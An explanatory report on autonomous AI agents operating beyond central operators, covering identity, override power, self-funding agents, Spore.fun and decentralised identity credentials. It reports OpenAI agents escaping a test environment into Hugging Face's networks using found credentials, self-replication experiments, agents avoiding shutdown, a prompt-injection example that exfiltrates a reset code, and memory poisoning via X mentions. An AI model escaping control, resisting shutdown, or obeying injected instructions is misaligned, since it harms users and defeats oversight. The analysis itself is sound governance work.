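# Autonomous AI agents beyond central control: the problems of identity, accountability and ethical alignment

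## What does a central operator do for an AI agent, and what is missing without one?

An AI agent is a software system that plans a task and carries it out through other software, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Current agents are built on large language models and can search the web, write and execute code, send messages and fill in forms. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, and its *operator* is whoever runs it and can in practice change or stop it. The companies that built the best-known agents also operate them, running them on their own computers and giving customers access through accounts. Other agents run on private machines, across the systems of several firms, or on networks that nobody owns. These agents raise questions of identity, accountability and ethics that a hosting company would otherwise settle, well or badly, as part of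 its service.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and uses a language model to decide, as it works, which actions to take, in what order and how many. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, but nobody has read through an agent's steps before it takes them. Whether a step is acceptable can also depend on the ones before it. Emailing a spreadsheet is routine, for example, unless the agent has just copied it from a confidential database. The operator matters because someone has to be able to see the whole sequence of steps and, if necessary, interrupt it.

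### A trip booked on one company's service

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 and has since retired in favour of ChatGPT Work, took on jobs such as arranging a flight to Springfield and two nights in a hotel under a price limit. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, the customer described the task in a chat window and the agent worked through it in a browser, reading pages from screenshots, clicking and typing. It could pause to ask for clarification. When a website required a password, the agent handed the browser to the customer, and the service captured no screenshots while the customer typed. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, records that the browser ran on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI and that some steps, such as checking out a shopping cart, needed the customer's input.

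The successor works in a similar way. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists finding flights as an example task. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that since 25 August the browser can also log in to websites, and that the session is kept on a computer at OpenAI. The payment itself may well happen elsewhere. In March, Hospitality Today's *OpenAI scales back in-ChatGPT shopping plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI was moving away from purchases inside the chatbot and towards sending people to outside sites to complete them.

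When the agent visits the airline's website, the airline may want to know whether the visitor really is ChatGPT. OpenAI lets it check with a *digital signature*, which almost everything in decentralised systems also depends on. A signature requires two matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The owner keeps the *private key* secret and publishes the *public key*. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check fails if even one character changes. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser signs its outgoing web requests this way and that OpenAI publishes the public keys. The signature identifies the service, but the fields that OpenAI lists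 do not name the traveller. OpenAI knows who the traveller is, but at this point the airline does not.

In this arrangement the operator supplies four things: a known account holder, records, rules it can enforce, and a way to stop the agent.

OpenAI could identify the account holder behind every task because it offered agent mode only on paid plans, which required a login and a payment. Administrators of a company's workspace could also decide which roles had access. OpenAI kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the customer deleted them, then removed them from its systems within 90 days. A limited number of authorised staff could open these records to investigate abuse or handle a legal matter. However, the logs available to corporate compliance officers contained the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, so an employer investigating a wrong booking would have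 found the request in them but not the clicks.

The operator can enforce rules because the agent's actions pass through the operator's machines. OpenAI kept a list of websites that the agent could not visit, and corporate customers could ask for additions. For the newer agents that companies build in their own workspaces, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes limits on the values an agent may pass to a connected app, such as a maximum fare for an agent that books travel. OpenAI also monitors the whole service. Its *Transparency & content moderation* describes automated detection combined with human review, and under its *Usage Policies*, people who break the rules may lose access.

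The agent was easy to stop. The customer could halt a task at any moment, and a workspace owner could switch agent mode off for everyone in the company. OpenAI eventually ended the product, and customers who preferred the old agent could not keep it running.

None of this guarantees good conduct. OpenAI gives the example of a malicious comment on a restaurant's web page that directs the agent to fetch a password-reset code from the customer's email and send it to a stranger. It concedes that its safeguards do not eliminate such risks. With a central operator, victims have somewhere to complain and one company has the means to respond, though it may not respond well.

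### The same trip without a single operator

Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, object that central services gather sensitive personal data in one place, lock users in, and leave a small group of people to make decisions for the rest of the world. They distinguish three things that can be moved out of a single company's control: data, computation and coordination between participants. Each can move without the others, so it makes sense to treat decentralisation as a matter of degree. Here, a *decentralised deployment* is any arrangement in which no single party controls all the systems an agent depends on.

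**Agents of several companies.** In the mildest case, the traveller's agent sends requests directly to the airline's agent and the hotel's agent instead of clicking through their websites. Shared protocols make this possible, including Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), for messages between agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. All four functions still exist, but they are divided among the companies. Each company knows its own customers, keeps its own logs, applies its own rules and can switch off its own agent. No company automatically has a record of the whole trip, and none can halt more than its own part of it.

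Without a central operator, misunderstandings between agents may go unnoticed. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 agent protocols and finds that most handle delivery and message format increasingly well but offer little support for checking that both sides mean the same thing. In its example, a request to book a flight to Springfield arrives intact, but the protocol has no built-in step for asking whether the sender meant Illinois or Massachusetts. A single agent booking the whole trip would make one mistake, recorded in one log. When three agents share the work, the airline can sell a seat to Illinois while the hotel reserves a room in Massachusetts, and each company's records will show that it did what the message asked.

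**An open-weight model on a private computer.** The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the trained numerical values that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Singh and colleagues point to the growing market for personal computers with chips built for this purpose. The traveller who runs such a model becomes the agent's operator. The traveller can still stop the agent by closing the program, but nobody else can stop it without compelling the traveller to do so. The model's developer cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. Records exist only if the traveller keeps them, and the traveller can edit them. The agent's rules apply only until the traveller removes them.

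Without a central operator, an agent no longer has an outside party that knows the user and can intervene. For a booking, this may matter less than it seems, because the airline still requires a passenger's name and the card company still requires a cardholder. These firms are central operators of other systems, and they restore some of the lost functions. They don't do this for a task that involves no purchase or login.

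**An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet.** Without a card company, an agent needs another kind of money, such as cryptocurrency recorded on a *blockchain*. This is a ledger copied across many independent computers, which follow common rules to agree on new entries. Each batch of entries contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous batch, so nobody can change past entries without being noticed. A *wallet* is software that holds the private key to an address on this ledger. An agent can hold the key as easily as a person can, and whoever has it can sign payments that the network carries out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that possession of the key gives control of the funds without any verified human identity, and that the blockchain's own rules provide no way to disable the wallet.

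How much this changes is in dispute. *The Agent Economy* (2026) maintains that today's agents cannot own assets and that everything they do ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. This is a fair description of the law and of agents on ordinary services, but not of every agent, since a few projects have already given agents their own wallets. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, notes that services such as Venice.ai sell the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. An agent with funds can therefore buy the use of a model from a seller who does not know who is buying.

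Qu and colleagues call an agent *self-sovereign* if it can sustain its own operation without ongoing human participation. (Self-sovereign *identity*, a separate idea, means an identity that its holder controls.) Paying its own way is one part of this, and they write the condition as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

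The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The right side is its total spending on running the model, outside tools, computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that satisfies the inequality needs no sponsor, though Qu and colleagues find only limited evidence that agents can sustain this for long. Such an agent still needs a computer, and if it runs on one rented server, the hosting company can shut it down however much money it has.

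So in this setting the host can still stop the agent and enforce whatever rules it has. A very durable record of payments also remains, but it shows addresses instead of the names found on a bank statement, and it doesn't show why the agent paid. There may be no account holder, and no card company can freeze an account or reverse a charge.

**An agent on a blockchain and protected hardware.** The last step is to remove the agent's dependence on one host. A blockchain can store programs, called *smart contracts*, as well as payments. A smart contract can hold and transfer assets according to its code, and once it is in place, nobody, including its author, can alter or end it unless the code allows it. In the trip example, a smart contract could hold the traveller's money and release it to the hotel once a confirmation arrives. The agent's language model has to run elsewhere, because every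 computer on a blockchain such as Ethereum repeats every instruction, and repeating a large model's work thousands of times would be far too expensive.

The owner of an ordinary rented machine could read or change the model and its private key. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to prevent this. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their keys inside a TEE, so that not even the person who launched them can extract the keys or sign in their place. A stranger can check what is running there through *attestation*. The TEE produces a fingerprint of the loaded code, with cryptographic evidence that the fingerprint is genuine, and the stranger compares it with the fingerprint of the expected program. A match shows that the expected program is running, but not that it will choose the right hotel or behave decently.

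Without a central operator, there is no known account holder, since anyone can launch an agent without approval. The ledger entries and the attestation remain as records, but the agent's reasoning stays sealed inside the processor. The only rules left are those that someone wrote into the code beforehand. The network executes them without exception, which is a strength if the rules are good and a serious problem if they contain an error. There may be no single party that can stop the agent.

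### Six layers, and what "no one can stop it" means

Hu and Rong (2026) give the fullest account of this last arrangement in *Sovereign Agents*. They ask who has *override power*, the ability to intervene decisively when a system has to stop or change. This is easy to answer for a cloud service, but for an agent on decentralised infrastructure the answer depends on six layers, each of which resists interference in its own way.

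| Layer | What it consists of | What stands in the way of an override |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Undersea cables, land fibre, data centres, wireless equipment | Telecommunications companies own it and national law applies, but no single break cuts off the world's connections |
| Internet protocol | Common rules for routing data between networks | Traffic can take another path when one closes |
| Blockchain | The shared ledger and its smart contracts | Changing or halting a contract takes agreement among a supermajority of the computers that confirm entries |
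| Hardware marketplace (DePIN) | A "decentralised physical infrastructure network", which matches computing jobs with independent owners of machines and pays them in tokens | The machines have many owners, and smart contracts handle the assignments and payments |
| TEE | The protected area of the processor | The machine's owner and operating system cannot inspect or modify the running code |
| Agent | The model, its memory and its private keys | All of it runs inside the protected area |

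The right-hand column describes what the designs are meant to do, not what they have been proven to guarantee. Hu and Rong write that an agent inherits protection from each layer and remains vulnerable to failures at any of them. A TEE, for example, hides the agent from the machine's owner, but the owner can still switch the machine off. The agent then survives only if its code and keys can be restored on another machine and something pays for that.

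For this reason, Hu and Rong describe a spectrum of *infrastructural hardness*, the degree to which the underlying systems resist intervention by a single party. An agent's position on it depends on factors such as how many machines run it, who holds the keys, and whether anyone can still change the code. One of their cases is Truth Terminal, an AI persona that attracted a $50,000 Bitcoin investment from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its public presence depended on a single X account, which the company could have suspended. Principals may also retain some control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a typical arrangement in which the agent has its own wallet and pays its own bills, but the principal holds the owner keys, sets the objective and collects the surplus.

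How hard an agent is to shut down does not depend on how clever or independent it is. Hu and Rong distinguish *autonomy*, working without continuous human direction, from what they call *sovereignty*, which means that in practice no one can end the agent's operation alone. An agent on a company's cloud may plan and act for days without help, but the company can still shut it down. A smart contract with three fixed rules has almost no autonomy, yet it may be almost impossible to remove. Moving the cloud agent unchanged onto the six-layer stack would increase its sovereignty without affecting its autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses "autonomy" more broadly, grading it in levels that start with a single automated task, and holds that full autonomy, its level A.5, entails the loss of the principal's control. The narrower usage is more helpful here because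 it separates two problems that need different remedies.

### The three questions of the LOKA paper

*LOKA Protocol* (Ranjan, Gupta and Singh, April 2025) argues that AI agents outside central control lack identity, accountability and ethical alignment. According to the paper, the spread of agents beyond centralised infrastructure raises the questions of who or what an agent is, whether others can verify, audit and trust its actions, and whether autonomous systems can reliably align with human values and avoid harmful behaviour that emerges from their interaction. The paper proposes Layered Orchestration for Knowledgeful Agents (LOKA), a set of shared technical layers that includes a universal identity for agents and a scheme by which agents vote on ethical questions.

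Ranjan and colleagues describe LOKA as a conceptual framework, leave prototypes and real-world simulations to future work, and acknowledge that deploying it at scale would need rigorous empirical validation. Ranjan told VentureBeat in *Beyond A2A and MCP* that the team saw it as "a foundational architecture and a call to reexamine the core elements" of how agents deal with one another. That call has held up better than some of the architecture's ambitions, because the three questions match real losses in the trip example. Identity corresponds to the loss of a known account holder, and ethical consensus to the loss of enforceable rules.

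The paper's question about accountability covers only how to check what an agent did, which is the function of records. It leaves out who compensates the traveller stranded in the wrong Springfield. None of the three questions covers who can stop an agent. Nobody needs to ask that on a central service, and Hu and Rong made it their main question only ten months later.

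## How far have agents spread beyond central operators?

Nobody has a reliable count of the agents that run outside a central service. A company has a record of the agents it hosts, but an agent on a private computer may not appear in anyone's records. The available figures cover registrations, token prices and payments, which can all rise without a working agent behind them.

### What the counts measure

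OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own machines. Qu and colleagues describe it as already able to pursue long-term goals with minimal human intervention, and they note that users have tried to make money with it through trading and freelance work. A download total would not measure how many such agents run beyond central control, because it would include copies that people used once or never. An agent on a private machine may also still send every step to a model on a company's servers. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) points out that the model's provider can halt such an agent at once by banning the account. The agent escapes that control only if it uses an open-weight model, such as a version of Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen, on hardware that its user controls.

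Agents on blockchains are easier to count because the ledger is public. ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents in registries on Ethereum and similar networks, has produced a large number of entries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classes 49.5% of them as empty placeholders, which often cannot be reached and which owners tend to create in batches. Another 47.0% have a complete description and respond, but their owners rarely returned after registering them, which suggests they were mass-produced from a template. Only 0.9% are classed as genuine. The remaining 2.6% or so show some later activity but have no working service.

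The totals for individual blockchains are just as misleading. Nearly all the genuine agents are on the Base network, while most entries on Ethereum itself are empty. The label "genuine" reflects only an engaged owner and a fuller list of declared functions. An agent can have both and still perform those functions poorly or need human help.

The market value of agent tokens is an even worse guide to how far agents have spread. Many projects issue a cryptocurrency token linked to an agent, and Hu and colleagues cite a combined value of $10 billion for decentralised agents by December 2024. That figure measures what traders would pay for the tokens. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on a study of more than 1,900 projects by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group. Most of the platforms showed no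 clear evidence that an agent was trading by itself, although their tokens were together worth more than $3 billion. Token holders collectively lost $191.7 million, and the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains.

Payments come closer to measuring activity. The web's original rules reserved status code 402 for "Payment Required", on the assumption that browsers would one day pay small sums for pages as they loaded them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), another IC3 study, this failed because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can make these decisions quickly under a policy its user sets once. The x402 protocol revives the idea by letting software pay over ordinary web traffic, mostly in *stablecoins*, tokens pegged to a currency such as the US dollar.

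It is unclear how much agents actually buy with cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues write that it is still not widely used for payments. They mention new pilot projects for agents and ask the industry to show measurable benefits instead of showing again that such payments are possible. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, goes further and says that software already executes financial transactions with no human involved. But that description also fits conventional trading programs, which follow fixed rules and do not plan. Counting x402 payments would not show how much agents buy either, because a transfer looks the same on the ledger whether an agent chose to buy something or one person moved money between two wallets.

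### Two agents with money of their own

Truth Terminal, the persona that received Marc Andreessen's $50,000, began in June 2024 as a performance-art experiment by Andy Ayrey. It wrote provocative and absurd posts for its own X account and had a cryptocurrency wallet. It is known largely for GOAT, a *memecoin*, or token whose price depends on attention rather than an underlying business. GOAT reached a peak valuation of $1 billion in December 2024.

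Accounts differ on who launched the GOAT coin. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued it, while their interview paper with Liu credits the agent's fans. If fans launched it, the agent was less independent, because it produced the posts and people built the market around them. Ayrey also considered putting the agent's assets in a charitable trust, with a board of trustees to guide the agent's development. That plan makes sense only if he could still decide where the assets went.

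Spore.fun was a more deliberate attempt to remove people. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing in trusted execution environments (TEEs), opened it to the public on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent was a language-model program inside one of Phala's TEEs, with its own wallet and X account. It launched a memecoin and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin reached a valuation of $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software copied its settings, made random changes and started a new agent with them. An agent that didn't reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

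Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. The reproduction rule worked as designed. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one agents. By 18 May 2025, none of the 13 descendants was still running. The original agent was, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

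Much of the trouble came from traders known as snipers, some of them automated. Anyone could see the wallets that paid for new launches, so snipers watched for the payment and bought a new coin's initial supply within the same block of transactions. Ordinary buyers got little, and the new agent lost the money it needed to keep running. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1", presumably the first attempts to launch offspring, since the original agent survived.

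The developers responded with a hasty patch that spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one that snipers had touched least. Legitimate buyers complained because this penalised them too. A later version ran launches at random, abandoned any with suspicious early buying, and published the coin's address only once buying looked normal. Hu and Rong compare this to an evolutionary arms race between predator and prey. The comparison overstates the agents' role, because people wrote the code that defended them. Hu and Rong also ask whether agents that need this much protection are really evolving "in the wild".

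The agents' memory was another weakness. The software stored every reply and mention an agent received on X and drew on them when it wrote new posts. The TEE prevented the machine's owner from editing this memory, but anyone with an X account could add to it. Trolls found that they could repeat an insult until the agent repeated it too. One person interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* described attackers who flooded an agent's feed with mentions of a coin called "Betty's token" until the agent treated the coin as its own.

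Differences in memory also led the agents to diverge. Adam and Eve had identical code but held separate conversations for about two weeks. When a developer then proposed letting the community contribute traits to their offspring, Adam's posts rejected any human involvement, while Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute this to the different contents of the two memories and to chance in the language model's output, not to any intention. The difference still matters for predicting such an agent's behavior, because inspecting the code would not have revealed it.

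The record does not support Phala's own claim that the project's agents "evolve without human intervention". The developers wrote the patches and had a kill switch that could end any agent. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that people who held a parent's tokens voted on proposals about the characteristics and purpose of its children. X also capped accounts at 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number for developer access, and could suspend accounts that it judged inauthentic. The agents did control their private keys and the content of their posts, although outsiders could influence the posts.

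### Why people build them

To find out what builders of decentralised agents want, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had experience deploying them, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They found the interviewees by writing to known developers and asking them for more names. They also analysed ten public recordings of talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. The speakers included Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. One researcher labelled the themes in the transcripts, and the others reviewed the labels.

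The main motive was distrust of other people. One developer said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said that if only the agent holds the keys to its tokens, its creators cannot suddenly sell them all and leave other investors with the loss. A third argued that nobody should deposit money with an agent unless a TEE can prove that no one has tampered with it. Several also objected to the concentration of power in central platforms. Continuity had some appeal too, since an agent can keep carrying out a group's policy after the people who wrote it have moved on.

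The reason about keys is the strongest of these, because the technology can deliver what it describes. The claim that AI doesn't trick people is much weaker. Hu and colleagues list deception, error and bias among the known faults of language models. They call the result a paradox, because people who no longer need to trust a human operator have to trust a model that may not deserve it. A kill switch would help, but it would restore the human control that the builders wanted to remove. Spore.fun had one anyway, and a developer explained that the server would stop running an agent if its market value fell for two weeks.

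The interviewees also disagreed about whether these agents are decentralised at all. One had built an agent whose developers could not get into its email or X account. Another said that in most projects the model runs off the blockchain and conversations take place on centralised platforms. A third said that most of today's agents fail once someone cuts off their data feeds or access to a model.

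Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. It also consists largely of people who build or sell this technology, so it is better evidence of how they justify their work than of what users want. One interviewee described users' motives as much less principled, saying that people experienced in cryptocurrency treated the money they put into Truth Terminal as game tokens and didn't mind losing it.

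### Can an agent pay its own way?

The builders' most ambitious idea is a self-sovereign agent, which needs no human sponsor. Qu and colleagues divide the path towards it into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, computing and money that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor closes the program or withdraws its access |
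| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, earn enough to cover its costs, and buy services | The host shuts down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and continue on them with its keys and memory | Hosts remove copies faster than the agent can make them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also test and install changes to its own code and strategy | The same, but the agent can now adapt to countermeasures |

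Most agents in use are at Level 1. The original Spore.fun agent had some of the features of Level 2, because its coin funded its computing. A Level 3 agent makes copies of itself so that it can continue when a host removes one of them. The Spore.fun agent's offspring were not a step to Level 3, because each was a new agent that had to raise its own money, and all of them depended on Phala's machines and the same developers' kill switch.

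Level 2 depends on the break-even condition, that expected revenue must cover all running costs. Qu and colleagues supply two figures that make it possible to try this out. One is a LinkedIn post whose author claimed that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. The other is the developer MiniMax's statement that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour. A week has 168 hours, so running the model without a break would cost $168. With $200 coming in, the condition for tools, cloud computing, transactions and retries, in dollars, becomes:

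$$200 - 168 = 32 \geq C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The agent would have $32 a week for expenses other than the model. If the model cost $1.20 an hour instead of $1, the agent would have nothing left to pay for a server. Running the model for only eight hours a day would cut its cost to $56 a week, leaving more for other expenses if the agent still earned as much.

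This is an illustration rather than a set of accounts, because the two figures describe different systems and come from people with a reason to make the numbers look good. The condition also concerns *expected* revenue, the average over good and bad weeks, and people rarely post about weeks when their agent earned nothing. The blogging agent's income came through a platform that could stop paying.

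More demanding work pays better, but agents fail at it more often. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from freelance projects in fields such as 3D modelling and architectural design. Manus, a commercial agent, completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent has to attempt an average of 40 jobs for each one that pays. If a job pays $200, the agent can spend at most $5 on each attempt without losing money, assuming clients keep hiring an agent that usually fails. But the score dates from 2025, and agents have improved since. At a success rate of 10%, the agent could spend $20 on each attempt.

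The original Spore.fun agent had far more money than any of this would bring in. At $1 an hour, the $114,000 in its wallet would pay for about 13 years of continuous model time, if it could spend it all. But the money came from speculators who bought its coin, not from customers paying for work. Qu and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of existing projects, most of which rely on memecoins alone and would suffer if a platform changed its rules.

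Qu and colleagues nevertheless call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility", arguing that all the parts already exist: wallets, cloud services that accept cryptocurrency, paid online work, and software that can update itself. But having the parts does not guarantee a system that works for months, and much of the evidence for this objection comes from their own paper. Small errors build up over long tasks, and an agent that modifies itself can break things that used to work. No benchmark yet measures both what agents earn and what they spend. They also concede that no fully self-sovereign agent currently exists, partly because making a profit is difficult.

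They reply that an agent could support itself with one narrow kind of task, or by earning only now and then. Their argument is stronger because running out of money need not be fatal. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty and can start again, even decades later, if anyone tops it up. Falling computing costs also help. So it is plausible that some agent will support itself before long, at least for a while. Qu and colleagues defend this claim more than the claim that many agents will do so. They write, for example, that central control "affects prevalence, not existence".

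The first agents to operate beyond central operators may be less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer sharing a wallet with the agent or taking part of its surplus, because both let the developer profit. With a shared wallet, the developer can also withdraw the money to stop the agent from buying more computing.

### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

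An agent can escape its operator's control and still be unable to keep running on its own. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls an agent *rogue* if it acts outside human control and *sovereign* if it pays its own bills and cannot be shut down from any single place. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were rogue, but they did not try to copy themselves or find other machines. Their models were still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have switched them off. A sovereign agent, on the other hand, might do lawful work for paying customers for years and never go rogue.

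Ball considers sovereign agents inevitable and thinks today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities. He is much less certain how many there will be, because running a large model always costs money. He expects competition to push down the price of online piecework until agents barely cover their costs, which would give some of them an incentive to commit crimes. This is conjecture, as he partly admits, but it follows from the break-even condition, because an agent with a $32 margin has little room for a fall in prices.

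He also reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as performance art or out of conviction. If they mean it, profitability may matter less than Qu and colleagues' condition implies, because a rich patron could give an agent enough money to run for years without earning anything.

The IC3 researchers issued a similar warning in their survey, first published in June 2026. Allen and colleagues use the term *unstoppable autonomous agents* for agents that nobody can shut down, possibly with their own wallets and social media accounts. Someone might deploy one deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape and copy itself. They worry that even an agent with a harmless purpose could do damage if its training captured that purpose imperfectly, and that agents with many different goals may all find it useful to gather resources and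 avoid being switched off. According to Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*, they also reject the claim that blockchains can make agents fully autonomous. These positions are compatible because a wallet and a blockchain may make an already capable agent harder to stop without being the source of its capabilities.

Allen and colleagues report that models had made working copies of themselves on the same machine in earlier experiments, but could not complete the whole process of copying themselves onto outside computers. They managed many of the separate steps, such as renting a server or writing a program that spreads itself. Identity verification was one of the main obstacles, because companies that rent out computers often want to know who the customer is. These tests came before the Hugging Face incident, so they may understate what the newest agents can do.

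## How can anyone tell which agent they are dealing with?

Identifying a person ultimately depends on their body. A passport photograph or a fingerprint connects a record to someone who stays recognisably the same over time and cannot be in two places at once. An AI agent has no such body, and its owner can copy it, run the copies side by side, give it a new model or erase its memory. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that many agents start each session with no memory of the last one anyway.

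A company that hosts an agent can avoid the problem by recording which account started each task. Without such a company, a hotel, for example, has to work out for itself whether the agent asking for a room is the one it dealt with last week.

### One agent or two?

Suppose a traveller runs a booking agent on a desktop computer, and the agent signs its messages to the hotel with a private key. The traveller copies everything, including the key, to a laptop, and both copies keep running. Later, the traveller switches the laptop copy to a cheaper language model. How many agents the hotel is now dealing with depends on what counts as the same agent.

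| What makes it the same agent | After the copying | After the laptop's change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Its key | One agent | One agent |
| Its code and weights | One agent | Two agents |
| Its principal | One agent | One agent |
| Its pattern of behaviour | One at first, perhaps two as their memories diverge | Probably two, if the hotel can notice the difference |

Identifying an agent by its key is the neatest method, but a completely different program would count as the same agent if a thief copied the key and attached it to that program. Identifying the agent by its code and weights (the model's trained numerical values) avoids this problem. But then every software update would create a new agent, and strangers who downloaded the same program and kept its default settings would all be running the same agent.

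Identifying an agent by its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, is enough for a hotel that needs to know where to send the bill. But it doesn't distinguish between the ten agents that one person may be running, and an agent that supports itself may have no principal. People recognise a correspondent they have never met by their behaviour, but behaviour is an unreliable way to identify agents. Spore.fun's Adam and Eve, for example, had identical code but ended up giving opposite answers.

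None of the four is correct for every purpose. A hotel that relies on an agent to make sensible bookings needs to know that the agent's model and memory are unchanged, but this doesn't matter to a hotel trying to collect an unpaid bill. So it helps to ask which of the four an identity scheme checks.

Otsuka and colleagues also list the running process as something to identify. A company can give each process a short-lived certificate, which would distinguish the desktop from the laptop, though the certificate doesn't show what the process will do next. But they cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, so the service receiving a request cannot identify which agent sent it.

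### Proving control of a key

Most proposals for agents outside a central service start with the key, because anyone can check a signature without asking a company for permission. They combine two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A *decentralised identifier* (DID) is an identifier tied to a cryptographic key that its holder controls, with no central issuer. A *verifiable credential* is a digitally signed statement by an issuer about a subject, which anyone can check. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, apply them to agents in a typical sequence:

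1. Whoever sets up the agent generates two pairs of keys. The administrative key can change the agent's identity record, and the operational key signs its everyday messages. The agent needs only the operational key, so a thief who steals it can impersonate the agent but cannot rewrite the record.
2. The same person registers a DID on a blockchain. Anyone who looks it up gets a short file, the *DID document*, containing the two public keys and an address for messages.
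3. The agent asks an issuer for credentials. The issuer tests the agent's claims, for example by running a benchmark or trying out its tools, and signs the ones it accepts.
4. When the agent contacts the hotel, the hotel's software replies with a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once.
5. The agent bundles the nonce with its credentials and signs the bundle with its operational key. An eavesdropper cannot reuse an old reply, because it would contain the wrong number.
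6. The hotel's software looks up the DID document and checks the signature against the public key in it. For each credential, it then checks that the issuer is on the hotel's own list of trusted issuers, that the issuer's signature is valid, that the credential is about this agent, and that it has not expired.

If every check succeeds, the hotel knows that whoever answered could use the operational key at the time, and that an issuer it trusts signed certain claims about that DID. It does not know whether only one program has the key, whether that program is still the one the issuer tested, whether the issuer's claims are true, or whether the agent will behave well. The traveller's desktop and laptop would both pass, before and after the change of model. The checks also do not establish whether the traveller has authorised the agent to book anything.

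A signed credential may reveal little about an agent. In a sample credential from the LOKA paper by Ranjan and colleagues, an organisation called trustAuthority01 signs a statement that an agent has a reputation score of 4.7 and complies with version 1.2 of LOKA's ethical rules. A valid signature would prove that trustAuthority01 issued the 4.7 and that nobody has since changed it to 4.9. It would not show whether the score is out of 5 or 10, who did the rating, or what the agent did to earn it.

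The sample is only an illustration, and Ranjan and colleagues say that a real credential would normally refer to a published definition of its fields. That would define the scale, but it wouldn't show whether the agent deserved its score, or whether the software now holding the key is the same software that earned it. The sample has an issue date in April 2025 but no expiry date, so as written the 4.7 would never expire.

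The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that works on digital identity, says one of its main worries is credentials that remain valid after the facts behind them have changed. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that a Kantara group tried to extend its existing list of identity risks to agents, but found that agents needed a separate list. That list includes *identity drift*, in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust and its permissions stay the same. It also includes *orphaned identities*, which remain after someone has retired the agent, and dormant credentials that an attacker could find and use.

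Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026) compiles these risks from the group's research and discussion, and does not try to estimate how likely or serious each one is. But usable credentials in the wrong hands are a real danger. In the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Biometric Update, OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another, so they did not need to forge anything.

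### Testing the agent at the moment of contact

Xu and colleagues accept that credentials go out of date, so AgentDID adds two tests. In the first, the hotel's software gives the agent a small practice task, such as summarising a passage, looking up the date and computing the passage's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the text changes. A quick, correct reply shows that the agent is online, can follow instructions and has working tools. In the second test, both sides compute a hash of their conversation so far. If the results differ, one of them has lost or altered part of it.

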